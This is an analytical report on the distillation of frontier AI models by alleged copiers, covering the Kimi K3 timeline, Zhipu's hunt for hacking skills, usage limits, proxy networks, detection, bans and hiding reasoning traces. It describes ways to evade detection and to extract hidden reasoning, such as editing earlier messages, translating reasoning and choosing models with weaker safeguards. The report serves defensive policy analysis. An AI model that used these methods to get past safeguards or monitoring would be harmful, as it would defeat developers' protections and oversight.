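| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends it for all users |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 |
| 26 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives the K3 dates, and Gordon (2026) gives the same launch date in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. Fable 5 was therefore available for about 18 days before K3's launch, three in June and fifteen in July.

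Moonshot employee Randy Xian gave the July dates in a sarcastic post on X, writing that the company must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes the post and reports that several outside experts also objected to the accusations, calling them political or reckless and pointing out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that AI researchers disagreed about whether the dates left Moonshot enough time to use Fable.

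The timing rules out a strong version of the claim. Training a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch takes far longer than 18 days, so Moonshot must have done nearly all of K3's original training before Fable 5 existed. Distillation also could not have supplied K3's design or the computing power behind it.

The timing is less of a problem for the weaker claim that Moonshot added Fable's answers during fine-tuning. Xian's count leaves out the three days in June. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent Claude over 23 million requests between May and July, or about 250,000 a day. At that rate, three days would have produced about 750,000 exchanges, nearly as many as the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train its student models on R1's reasoning. Moonshot would then have had almost five weeks to train on them. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which shows that a prepared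 copier can start collecting almost immediately.

This calculation only shows that Moonshot could have done it. It assumes that Moonshot sent all its traffic to Fable, but Anthropic says that the vast majority of the customer requests in its ten-day sample went to Opus. Anthropic did not accuse Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 in its September report, although it had the records and good reason to mention it. Anthropic may have withheld some findings, and the agencies may have their own intelligence. But the agencies do not say how many Fable exchanges there were or explain how they know that the data went into K3.

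Chow notes that Kratsios did not present evidence of this either. At the same time, Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Both accusations support the case for tighter controls on China, which the administration was already pursuing. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, quotes an earlier White House memo in which Kratsios accused China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models.

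Moonshot and the Chinese government have their own interests at stake, since a finding that K3 depended on Fable would damage Moonshot's reputation and might bring sanctions. China responded in July that its AI sector had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In the post, Xian argues about dates but does not deny that Moonshot trained on Claude.

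OpenAI's disclosure adds little to the case about K3 because the campaign it described peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after K3's launch. Moonshot could have used that material for a later model, but not for the version of K3 it launched.

In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that distillation from Claude, probably much of it from Fable, is "clearly part of the story" of K3's ability but "nothing close to the whole story". He argues that K3 performs about as well in practice as one would expect from a Chinese model of its size. His reading is reasonable, but he infers the use of Fable from circumstances and has no records showing it.

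K3's high scores do not show where its abilities came from. A company that trained a much larger model would expect better results with or without Claude's answers. K3 outscored Opus 4.8 on one test, but Moonshot did not necessarily need a stronger teacher for that, since students larger than their teachers have outperformed them in mathematics experiments. Tests of K3's hacking ability also measure the skill without identifying its source.

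Even if Moonshot did train on Fable 5, it would mostly have collected answers on subjects that the safeguard classifiers allow. Any restricted skill would therefore have had to come mainly from Fable's general reasoning or ordinary coding work. Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking even when the training data contains little about those subjects.

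That would be the report's most important result for tiered release, but Anthropic gives no details of the models, the data or the size of the effect. In the published chemistry experiments, by contrast, harmless answers helped much less when their subject was further from the dangerous one. Perhaps Anthropic's researchers used far more data, or trained on reasoning that carries over more easily between subjects.

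### Zhipu and hacking skills

Most of the alleged campaigns sought commercially useful skills, such as programming. The exception is Zhipu, which Anthropic says targeted the hacking skills of leading American models before releasing its own GLM 5.3.

Zhipu's researchers allegedly turned public collections of software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text. They first tried to use Fable 5 as the teacher but eventually gave up because its cyber safeguards interfered so much. They then collected solutions from another American developer's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. According to Anthropic, they chose these two models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

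This is the most direct public allegation that a copier tried to obtain a dangerous skill. It rests only on Anthropic's account, which reflects well on the company because it says that Anthropic's newest safeguards worked and that a competitor's model was easier to copy. Anthropic does not explain how it learned the researchers' reasons. It also could not have seen all of the other developer's traffic, although it could have read the solutions that Zhipu sent to Opus for grading. The NSA, CISA and FBI separately report that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Anthropic does not name the other model, so the two accounts may describe different campaigns.

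Anthropic also does not say that the solutions went into GLM 5.3 or made it better at hacking. A computer can check the answer to a capture-the-flag challenge, so Zhipu could plausibly have discarded the failed attempts and trained only on the ones that worked. But it could also have used the same challenges for reinforcement learning without a teacher. Even if GLM 5.3 were good at hacking, that would not by itself show whether the skill came from the American model or from practice on public data.

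For tiered release, the choice of teacher model may matter more than the outcome of the copying. If Anthropic's account is right, Fable's safeguards worked as intended, and Zhipu still found another capable model to query. A developer can protect its own public tier, but a copier needs only one sufficiently capable model with weaker protection. In this case, one of the substitutes was an older model that Anthropic was still selling.

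## Do usage limits, identity checks and traffic detection stop copying?

Besides filtering requests with safeguard classifiers, developers limit how much each customer can use a model, check identities and ban accounts. These measures make large-scale copying slower and more expensive. They do much less to stop someone who wants to copy one dangerous skill, because a few thousand answers may be enough to teach it to another model.

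### Limits on each account

A usage limit counts the requests or tokens sent from one account and returns an error once the count passes a ceiling. In a common version, an account starts with an allowance of $B$ requests, and the allowance refills at a rate $r$. Over a period $T$ the account can send at most $B+rT$ requests, so a copier with $k$ accounts can send

$$Q=k\,(B+rT)$$

The developer sets the limits on each account, but the copier chooses how many accounts to use. If each account may send 100 requests a day, one account needs 50 days to collect 5,000 answers, while 50 accounts need one day. The developer can't lower the limit very far, because a paying programmer may run many long tasks a day.

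Real campaigns have spread their traffic across many accounts, so that each sent relatively little. The three that Anthropic reported in February made 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account. When Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, it sent almost 300,000 through 5,380 accounts in ten days, fewer than six per account per day. At the peak of the July campaign against OpenAI, 4,000 users sent 16,000 matching prompts, or four each on average.

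The table shows how many accounts a copier would need at each of these averages to reach two targets. The first is the 5,000 harmless answers that closed 39% of the gap on chemical weapons tasks. The second is the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to teach its student models general reasoning.

| Observed traffic | Requests per account | Accounts for 5,000 answers | Accounts for 800,000 answers |
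|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns Anthropic reported in February | 670 | 8 | 1,200 |
| Moonshot's customer requests, ten days | 56 | 90 | 14,000 |
| Peak of the campaign against OpenAI, two days | 4 | 1,250 | 200,000 |

These figures are rough because the periods differ, an exchange does not always yield a training example, and usage varied widely around the averages. Moonshot made 3.4 million of the exchanges in the February total through "hundreds" of accounts, so its accounts averaged at least 3,400 each. Still, a limit strict enough to make broad copying impractical would leave narrow copying feasible for a small group.

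### Proxy networks and how developers find them

Few copiers open thousands of accounts themselves, since they can rent them from a proxy network. Anthropic describes networks with no single point of failure, in which a new account replaces each banned one. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A pool of that size can carry a lot of traffic without any account standing out. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of nearly 3 million requests a day at the peak of Alibaba's campaign. Spread evenly over 20,000 accounts, that would be about 150 requests a day from each.

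Developers therefore look for links between accounts. The simplest is payment details, since one card may pay for many accounts. Timing can also link accounts, since a copier may synchronize many of them to spread the work and collect more answers, as DeepSeek allegedly did. Developers also compare the wording of prompts. Anthropic gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send that request, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

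Each of these links takes some effort to hide. A copier can pay with different cards, send requests at irregular times, have a cheap model reword every prompt, and mix in other customers' requests to make the accounts look more varied. The focus on one subject is harder to hide, because the copier wants answers on that subject. But 5,000 questions about organic chemistry, spread over 90 accounts, would not stand out much among those from thousands of students and chemists.

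### Queries that look ordinary

Researchers were trying to recognise copiers by their queries before large language models were widely available. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani and colleagues, 2018) estimated how much of a model a user, or a group of users working together, had already learned. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) measured how far each new query lay from the same user's earlier ones. For ordinary users, these distances roughly followed a bell curve. The copying attacks of the time used artificial inputs, often made by slightly altering earlier ones, and their distances did not fit the curve. The test caught every attack the researchers tried and raised no false alarms.

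That success depended on how the attackers chose their queries. In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz copied image classifiers using ordinary photographs, which leave much less for a test for artificial inputs to detect. A test that looks for a pattern in one client's queries also needs enough queries to show one, and four prompts from an account are too few.

Karchmer (2023) examined whether a better test could solve the problem, in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*. An observational defence is one that tries to detect copying from the queries alone. Karchmer asks two things of it: it should let ordinary customers use the model freely, and it should stop copiers before they can reconstruct the model. The conflict between these aims follows from a simple inequality. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference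 that any practical test can find between a copier's queries and a customer's. Then for every such test,

$$\Pr[\text{flag}\mid\text{copier}]\;\le\;\Pr[\text{flag}\mid\text{customer}]+\delta$$

If $\delta$ is close to zero, a test that flags one customer in a thousand also catches only about one copier in a thousand.

The hard part is showing that a copier can make $\delta$ that small and still learn something. Karchmer built on earlier work with Ran Canetti that used a cryptography problem called learning parity with noise. Someone picks a secret subset of positions in a string of bits. For many random strings, they then report whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, with occasional errors. Cryptographers believe that nobody can efficiently find the secret from these reports, or even tell the reports from random bits. A copier can use this to disguise carefully chosen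 queries as random ones while keeping the key needed to use the answers. Karchmer proved that, if the problem is as hard as cryptographers think, no efficient observational defence can meet both requirements for every model in a class that includes small decision trees.

Decision trees are far simpler than language models, and nobody has proved the same result for Claude or GPT. The theorem also considers only the queries, while developers can use payment details, devices and network addresses too. But an attacker doesn't need cryptography to make the queries used to copy a language model look ordinary. In the chemistry experiments, the attacker asked questions about soap and cheese that a real customer might have sent.

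### Checking who the customer is

If the queries look ordinary, the developer can make accounts harder to get. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. OpenAI took the cruder step of limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card, starting around 2 November, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. OpenAI's usage policies of 20 November also require intermediaries to get approval before reselling access to its models.

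These rules raise the price of each account, so they hurt a copier who needs 200,000 accounts far more than one who needs 90. They also cover only the person who opens the account, so a genuine customer can pass every check and then sell the answers or share the login.

Copiers can avoid identity checks by using stolen credentials. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use an account, and customers sometimes publish theirs by accident in code repositories, apps or software packages. Cornelißen relays Anthropic's description of a market in such keys. A copier who uses one appears in the developer's records as the rightful owner, who has already passed verification.

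Anthropic also treats account age as a warning sign. It says in *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, that it sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among new accounts. It therefore started with API accounts created on or after 31 August when it restricted editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Older accounts remained exempt on four models, including Fable 5.1, and this presumably made those accounts more valuable to resellers. The restriction covers every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

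On some models, including Fable 5.2, only the account that produced encrypted reasoning, or an account linked to it, can now use that reasoning in a later request. Anthropic says this makes it harder for copiers to move saved sessions to new accounts after a ban. The restriction does not affect visible answers that a copier has already saved, and the chemistry experiments needed only visible answers.

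### What bans and charges achieve

Anthropic and OpenAI both ban accounts in large numbers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, describes the company's newer measures. By then, the Chinese journalist 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. A Chinese summary of it, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), says that OpenAI bans whole networks at once and removes thousands of accounts a week, sometimes tens of thousands, and that the rate rose sharply over the summer.

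These counts measure the developers' effort but don't show how much data copiers kept. A rising number of bans could mean that detection has improved, that there are more attacks, or that the same copiers are replacing their accounts faster. To work out how much bans reduce copying, an outsider would need to know how many answers an account collects before its ban and how many copiers the developer never notices. Developers don't publish the first number, and nobody can know the second. Anthropic estimates a 90 to 99% reduction in the data distillers collect, but that figure mainly concerns the reasoning the company hides from users.

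Stopping copying quickly matters more than the number of bans, but even two hours can be enough to collect a lot of data. At the peak rate attributed to Alibaba, a copier would collect about 250,000 exchanges in that time, fifty times the size of the chemistry training set. The earliest activity OpenAI observed in the July campaign was in the first week of the month. The activity did not peak until 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI fully disrupted the campaign on the 28th.

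Anthropic has also made failed attempts more expensive. Accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September the company has charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard in question wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Suppose each request costs $p$ whether or not it succeeds, the safeguards block a share $b$ of them, a new account costs $a$, and an account delivers $n$ usable answers before its ban. Then

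$$\text{cost per usable answer}=\frac{p}{1-b}+\frac{a}{n}$$

Charging for blocked requests raises the request cost per answer, and banning accounts faster raises the account cost per answer. Suppose a request costs 5 cents, an account costs $20, and each account delivers 50 answers. With no blocking, each answer costs 45 cents. If the safeguards block 90% of requests, each answer costs 90 cents, so 5,000 answers cost $4,500 and 800,000 cost $720,000. A cost of $720,000 might deter a company, but $4,500 would not deter many people who seriously wanted a weapon.

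In an elicitation attack, the copier would usually pay even less, because the new charges and limits apply to requests that set off a safeguard, and most harmless questions don't. The main exception is a subject that the developer blocks broadly, as Anthropic does with biology and chemistry on Fable 5.

### Clouds and secondhand conversations

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude on their cloud platforms, and the proxy networks Anthropic describes spread requests across these platforms as well as Anthropic's own interface. When a cloud company handles the billing, it may hold the payment records that would link one account to another, so a search for shared payment cards needs its cooperation. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation with cloud providers, other AI developers and the authorities. Its restriction on editing conversations also covers customers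 of all three clouds, because a model-level rule works wherever the request comes from.

Resold conversation logs, such as those that SenseTime allegedly bought, are harder to stop because the copier sends no requests. The app's users asked questions for their own purposes, so their traffic has no distillation pattern. If the developer bans the app that sold the logs, its users lose access but the buyer keeps the data.

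The supply of such records can be large. The imitation models of 2023 learned partly from about 50,000 conversations that users had posted online. A buyer of logs gets whatever the users asked about, so logs are a poor source for an unusual skill. They would be better for hacking than for chemical weapons, since programmers do a lot of debugging and code review in their normal work. But a reseller can select the conversations on one subject, or run the service to attract customers who work on it. Developers can forbid all this in their terms, as OpenAI's new rule on intermediaries does in part, but they have to find the reseller to enforce those terms.

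### False accusations and lost revenue

Stricter detection also catches people who are not copying anything. Copiers are rare among customers, so even an accurate test produces many false alarms. If 100 of a developer's million accounts belong to copiers, a test that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 90 copiers and about 1,000 honest customers. Looking at groups of accounts helps, because a coincidence is less likely to recur across hundreds of them. But a student who shares a login or a company that tests its software automatically can still resemble part of a copying network.

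Cornelißen describes one such complaint, posted anonymously on the forum Hacker News on 24 November. The poster wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. They said the company trained no models, and suspected that the cause was the automated tests it ran every time it changed its AI settings. Anthropic's terms do not prohibit such tests, but the tests resemble copying because they send many similar requests and save the answers. The poster gave no evidence and did not publish Anthropic's message, and other users thought a stolen key was a more likely cause. Either way, the company would have trouble proving its innocence, and Anthropic's commercial terms make it responsible for everything done through its account.

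OpenAI disabled many ChatGPT accounts on 8 November. 机器之心 found that many of the reported bans affected accounts that were resold, shared or used to give other programs access through a subscription. Student accounts and accounts bought in countries with lower prices were also banned. But some people said they had only used the service normally, including one who read academic papers with the free version. 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reports that subscribers paying $200 a month also lost access, some without notice. Many users guessed that the bans were related to distillation, but OpenAI had made no statement when 机器之心 published its report. In an earlier case, OpenAI wrongly banned a security researcher for reverse engineering and took 11 days to restore the account.

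In testimony to the US Senate in April, Helen Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping AI products easy to use. Small businesses are more likely to be affected than large ones, which can ask their account managers to reverse a mistaken ban. The problem is worse for independent security researchers, because their legitimate work resembles what the developer is trying to stop.

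Developers also lose money when they block copiers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful revenue" by turning away copiers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. The chemistry training set contained 9.7 million tokens, so if a developer blocked 99% of a trillion tokens, the remaining 10 billion would still be about a thousand times as many as that set contained.

Anthropic acknowledges that doing nothing would be easier, because the copiers are paying customers. Banning them may also just send them to a competitor. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have started sharing information about preventing distillation, so a payment card or prompt pattern that one company flags could alert the others. However, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation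 Attacks* (2026) lists Grok among the models that Chinese companies allegedly copied, and Grok's developer, xAI, is not one of the three. Sharing information also cannot remove the differences between companies' safeguards, which Zhipu allegedly exploited when it chose which model to copy.

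## Does hiding a model's reasoning stop copying?

Limits and bans reduce the number of answers a copier can collect. Developers can also make each answer less useful for training, mainly by hiding the reasoning trace. Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google see the full final answer but usually only a summary of the reasoning. Student models learn less from summaries than from full traces, but the size of the gap depends on whether the copier then uses reinforcement learning, which can make up for poor training data.

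### Why copiers want the reasoning

Suppose a model solves a contest problem whose answer is 204. A student model that sees only the number learns nothing about how to reach it. The reasoning trace may run to thousands of words, including the approaches the model tried and dropped and the places where it checked its arithmetic. In software work, the answer might be a corrected file, while the trace would also include the explanations of the bug that the model considered and why it rejected them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls traces a prime target for copiers because they reflect how a model reaches an answer.

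The difference also appears in the training objective. Write $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the trace and $y$ for the final answer. A copier who has all three trains the student to minimise

$$L_{\text{trace}}=-\log p_\theta(z\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

The first term teaches the student to reason as the teacher did, and the second teaches it to answer on the basis of that reasoning. Without the trace, the copier is left with

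$$L_{\text{answer}}=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

which trains the student to jump straight from the question to the answer. That may be enough for a factual question, but it is little help with a problem that takes fifty steps. A copier can put a summary in place of $z$, although the student then learns to reason in summaries.

Google first showed users Gemini's reasoning traces, then hid them. According to the newsletter Interconnects, fear of distillation was the likely reason, and some prominent early research on reasoning had built on Gemini. Providers now show summaries that vary in detail. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries were the most concise and GPT-5 mini's the most verbose.

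### What students learn from summaries

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested how well summaries protect against copying, using their own models as teachers. Anthropic published its results in October. According to 许, student models trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in open-source software. Students trained on summaries scored 71.8%, a difference of 43 of the test's 500 tasks.

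To work out how much the summaries leaked, one also needs the student's score before training, which 许's report does not give. If $u$ is that score, then the summaries provided this share of the improvement that full traces provided:

$$\frac{71.8-u}{80.4-u}$$

Summaries alone would have given a student 72% of the improvement if it started at 50%, but only 17% if it started at 70%. In the first case, hiding the traces would have achieved little. A comparison with students trained only on final answers would also help, because the summaries may have added little beyond the answers.

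OpenAI published a similar experiment on computer security in November. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes it in detail in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). The teacher, a model in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on coding and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the reasoning summaries that users can see and another on the full traces, then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning. It tested them on SEC-bench Pro, a security test, and ExploitBench, the browser-exploit test that Anthropic used on Mythos 5.

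The table gives the scores in percent when the students had the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count.

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
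| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Full traces produced the better student in all four comparisons. The teacher had done only permitted work, so OpenAI concluded that a large leak of such traces could give a student skills beyond the original tasks. That would be a serious problem for tiered release, since a public tier has to allow ordinary coding and much defensive work.

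日本時事新聞 gives no score for the untrained student either. But since scores can't fall below zero, the table shows that before reinforcement learning the summaries added at most 1.5 points on SEC-bench Pro and at most 13.9 on ExploitBench. Measuring their contribution to the later scores would require a third student, trained with reinforcement learning but without distillation.

Reinforcement learning raised the scores more than the choice of training data did. With reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored higher on both tests than the student trained on full traces did without it. A copier with only summaries and a supply of checkable tasks could therefore still train a fairly capable student, though the student trained on full traces still scored higher when both had reinforcement learning.

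The lead depended on how long the students could reason. With a budget of about 16,000 tokens after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, 18.0% against 13.6%. Perhaps the other student had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens before it finished. This result should not reassure developers much, because an attacker can pay for more tokens. OpenAI says it will repeat the experiment with other students and training procedures.

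### Rebuilding the traces

Both companies trained students on the unedited summaries. A copier can instead use the summaries and answers to write new traces that fill in the missing reasoning. The new traces don't have to match the hidden ones, as long as a student learns from them.

Javaheri and colleagues first tested this with an open teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so that they could compare rebuilt traces with the real ones. The student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model. Immediately after distillation, the student trained on rebuilt traces was weaker than the one trained on real traces. After reinforcement learning, the two performed essentially the same on the harder mathematics tests, and both did better than a student that had no distillation. On GSM8K, an easier test, training on rebuilt traces sometimes made the student forget more of what it already knew.

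The researchers also tried three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the first two, they obtained the full hidden traces through a security flaw, which they reported to the companies. Again, rebuilt and full traces gave similar results after reinforcement learning. Google had already fixed the flaw in Gemini, so the researchers could not train a student on its full traces for comparison.

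Reinforcement learning can make up for rough traces because it only needs the student to succeed occasionally. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A student that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has less than a 2% chance of producing a solution to reward in 16 attempts, so it learns almost nothing from the problem. If rough traces raise its success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 56%. Better traces might raise the success rate to 10% and the chance to 81%, but students trained on either kind of trace would have successes to learn from. The experiments fit this account. Distillation increased the range of problems that students could solve within many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made them more accurate on a single attempt.

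In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, the gap remained after reinforcement learning. The two results may be compatible, since OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning and did not rebuild the traces first. The tasks also differed. Exploiting a browser flaw takes many more steps than solving a school mathematics problem, and a short summary may leave out too much of the work to reconstruct. OpenAI's figures probably overstate the protection that summaries give against a determined copier, while the results from small mathematics models could understate it for hacking.

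Reconstructed traces have also been weak on coding in other work. *TraceForge* (2026) reports that an earlier method, Trace Inversion, produced synthetic traces that taught student models better than answers alone, and in some settings better than the original traces. These traces did worse on coding, where their style and format did not match. A rebuilt trace can beat the original when it suits a small student better than the teacher's own reasoning does. *TraceForge* builds on this by aiming for traces in the style of the student's own model family.

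Withdrawing the reasoning summaries would not necessarily stop copying, because some researchers are trying to rebuild reasoning from the prompt and final answer alone. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) addresses one difficulty with this approach, that a system trained to imitate one model's reasoning may do poorly on a model that reasons differently.

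### How developers protect the exact traces

Copiers have kept trying to get the real traces, presumably because they consider them better than reconstructions. In February, Anthropic said Moonshot had moved from broad collection to a more targeted effort to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. The July campaign against OpenAI had the same aim. The NSA, CISA and FBI list reasoning extraction among the advanced tactics of Chinese copiers.

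Hidden reasoning does not always stay with the developer. Programming interfaces can return it to the customer in encrypted form, so that the model can pick up its earlier thinking in a later request. Although the customer cannot read the encrypted reasoning, a model can, and in 2026 Panfilov and colleagues showed that an attacker could get a cheaper model in the same family to reveal a stronger model's reasoning word for word. Javaheri's group later used this flaw.

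Both companies have since tied the encrypted reasoning more closely to the conversation that produced it. With GPT-6.2, if someone changes an earlier message, OpenAI's system discards all the reasoning that came after it. Anthropic restricts editing of earlier messages for the same purpose. Both companies also prevent older models, which have weaker protections, from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

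Classifiers look for attempts to make the model repeat its reasoning in readable form. OpenAI screens requests for such attempts and screens output for leaks, including the values a model passes to outside tools, where reasoning could leak without appearing in the answer. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier that wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. 许 says that it comes close to the standard of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons, and that it has caught several new techniques, including requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language.

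OpenAI has also used adversarial training, in which the model is trained on attacks that once succeeded and learns to refuse them while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Those requests are hard to tell apart from attacks, because a student who asks how Claude or GPT solved an equation wants something quite similar to what a copier wants.

### How far extraction has fallen

OpenAI tested its protections using six AI models as attackers. The attackers adapted their approach to the responses they got and had only the information an outside user would have. The table gives their average success rate.

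| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original protections | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated protections |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, extracting one trace from an earlier request would have taken about two attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 500 on GPT-6.2 Astra. For the current request, the number would have risen from about four to 111. Extracting thousands of traces from GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore be expensive for a copier and would generate a lot of suspicious traffic.

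Real attempts are not independent, however. A copier who finds one wording that works can reuse it until the developer notices, so the cause of the remaining successes matters more than their average rate. A success rate of 0.9% could come from chance or from a single technique that works reliably on certain requests. The test also did not include skilled human attackers with months to prepare. The two models belong to different generations, so some of the improvement may come from the newer model rather than its protections. OpenAI has begun applying some of the new measures to GPT-6 Astra, and testing that model before and after the change would separate the two effects.

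The 90 to 99% fall that Anthropic reported in October is based on early evidence from its own platform. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more specific claim that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

A fall of this size in real traffic is good evidence that the known methods of extraction stopped working well. It is weaker evidence about methods Anthropic has not discovered, because the company can only count the extraction it detects. Some copiers may also have moved to another developer's model, which would lower Anthropic's count without reducing copying overall. Anthropic warns that this will happen if its competitors don't build similar defences.

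Even a perfect defence of the traces would leave the answers visible, and the chemistry experiments needed only those. An agent, a model that carries out a long task with tools, reveals more than a chatbot because the customer can also see the commands it runs and the code it changes. Javaheri and colleagues therefore expect reconstruction to work for agents too, but they have not tested it.

### What honest users lose

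The new protections have made some software harder to build. Programs that run long tasks often shorten the conversation to save money, for example by summarizing old messages or trimming tool output. On GPT-6.2, the system then discards the reasoning that came after the edited part. The model has to reason again, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation without rewriting it, and offers its own way to shorten one without losing the later reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its customers also had to change their software.

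Anthropic's error rate of under 0.1% still means up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests in every million legitimate ones, and the customer pays for them. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's document gives no figure for wrongly blocked requests. This makes OpenAI's results harder to judge, since a developer can reduce extraction by refusing more questions about how the model reached an answer.

O’Shei objects to hidden reasoning on other grounds. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them to supervise an agent. O’Shei concedes that a trace is not always reliable, but argues that it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Suppose an agent assigned to tidy a database plans to delete it because that is quickest. The full trace might show the customer this plan in time to stop it, whereas a summary might not.

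The developers reply that exact traces are too valuable to copiers and that customers still get summaries. OpenAI's main evidence for the first point is its security experiment, in which traces from permitted work still improved the student model's ability to exploit flaws. Summaries can also protect customers, since they reportedly keep a model from leaking passwords and access keys that appear in its reasoning.

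This answers only part of the objection. A summary may omit the sentence that would have worried the customer, who cannot check it against the full trace. The developer can still read the full trace for signs of trouble, but it may not know what the customer's agent was supposed to do. A bank, for example, knows better than OpenAI which of its records an agent should never touch.

A more detailed summary would help with supervision, but it would also give a copier more to learn from. Javaheri and colleagues see the same conflict in final answers. If a developer removed steps from a mathematical proof, a copier would learn less from it, but a mathematician who asked for it would have to fill in the gaps. They expect competition to discourage developers from weakening their answers much to prevent copying, because most users would choose a better model over a better-protected one.

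Developers could offer full traces to vetted customers, as they already do with some dangerous skills. This would restore the check for large companies that run agents on important systems, but not for smaller customers who cannot pass the vetting.

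## Can answers be altered so that they teach a copy less?

A copier who never sees a model's hidden reasoning can still train a student model on its visible answers. Developers could alter those answers so that people can still use them but the student learns less, which researchers call output perturbation. This can work against a copier who trains on every answer as it arrives. But copiers who clean up the text, ask again or give more weight to the better answers have recovered most of what their students would have lost.

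### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that other researchers have tested most. It changes how the teacher picks each token. At many points in a text, several tokens are suitable, and the method favours the ones that would most harm a student trained on them.

The developer doesn't know which student the copier will use, so it calculates the harm on a stand-in. Write $\phi$ for the stand-in's weights, $p_\phi$ for its probabilities, and $\ell(\phi)$ for its loss on the task that the developer wants to protect. Let $c$ be the text so far and $v$ a candidate for the next token. If the stand-in takes one small training step of size $\eta$ on $v$, its loss changes by about

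$$\eta\,\nabla\ell(\phi)\cdot\nabla\log p_\phi(v\mid c)$$

If this number is positive, learning $v$ makes the stand-in worse at the task.

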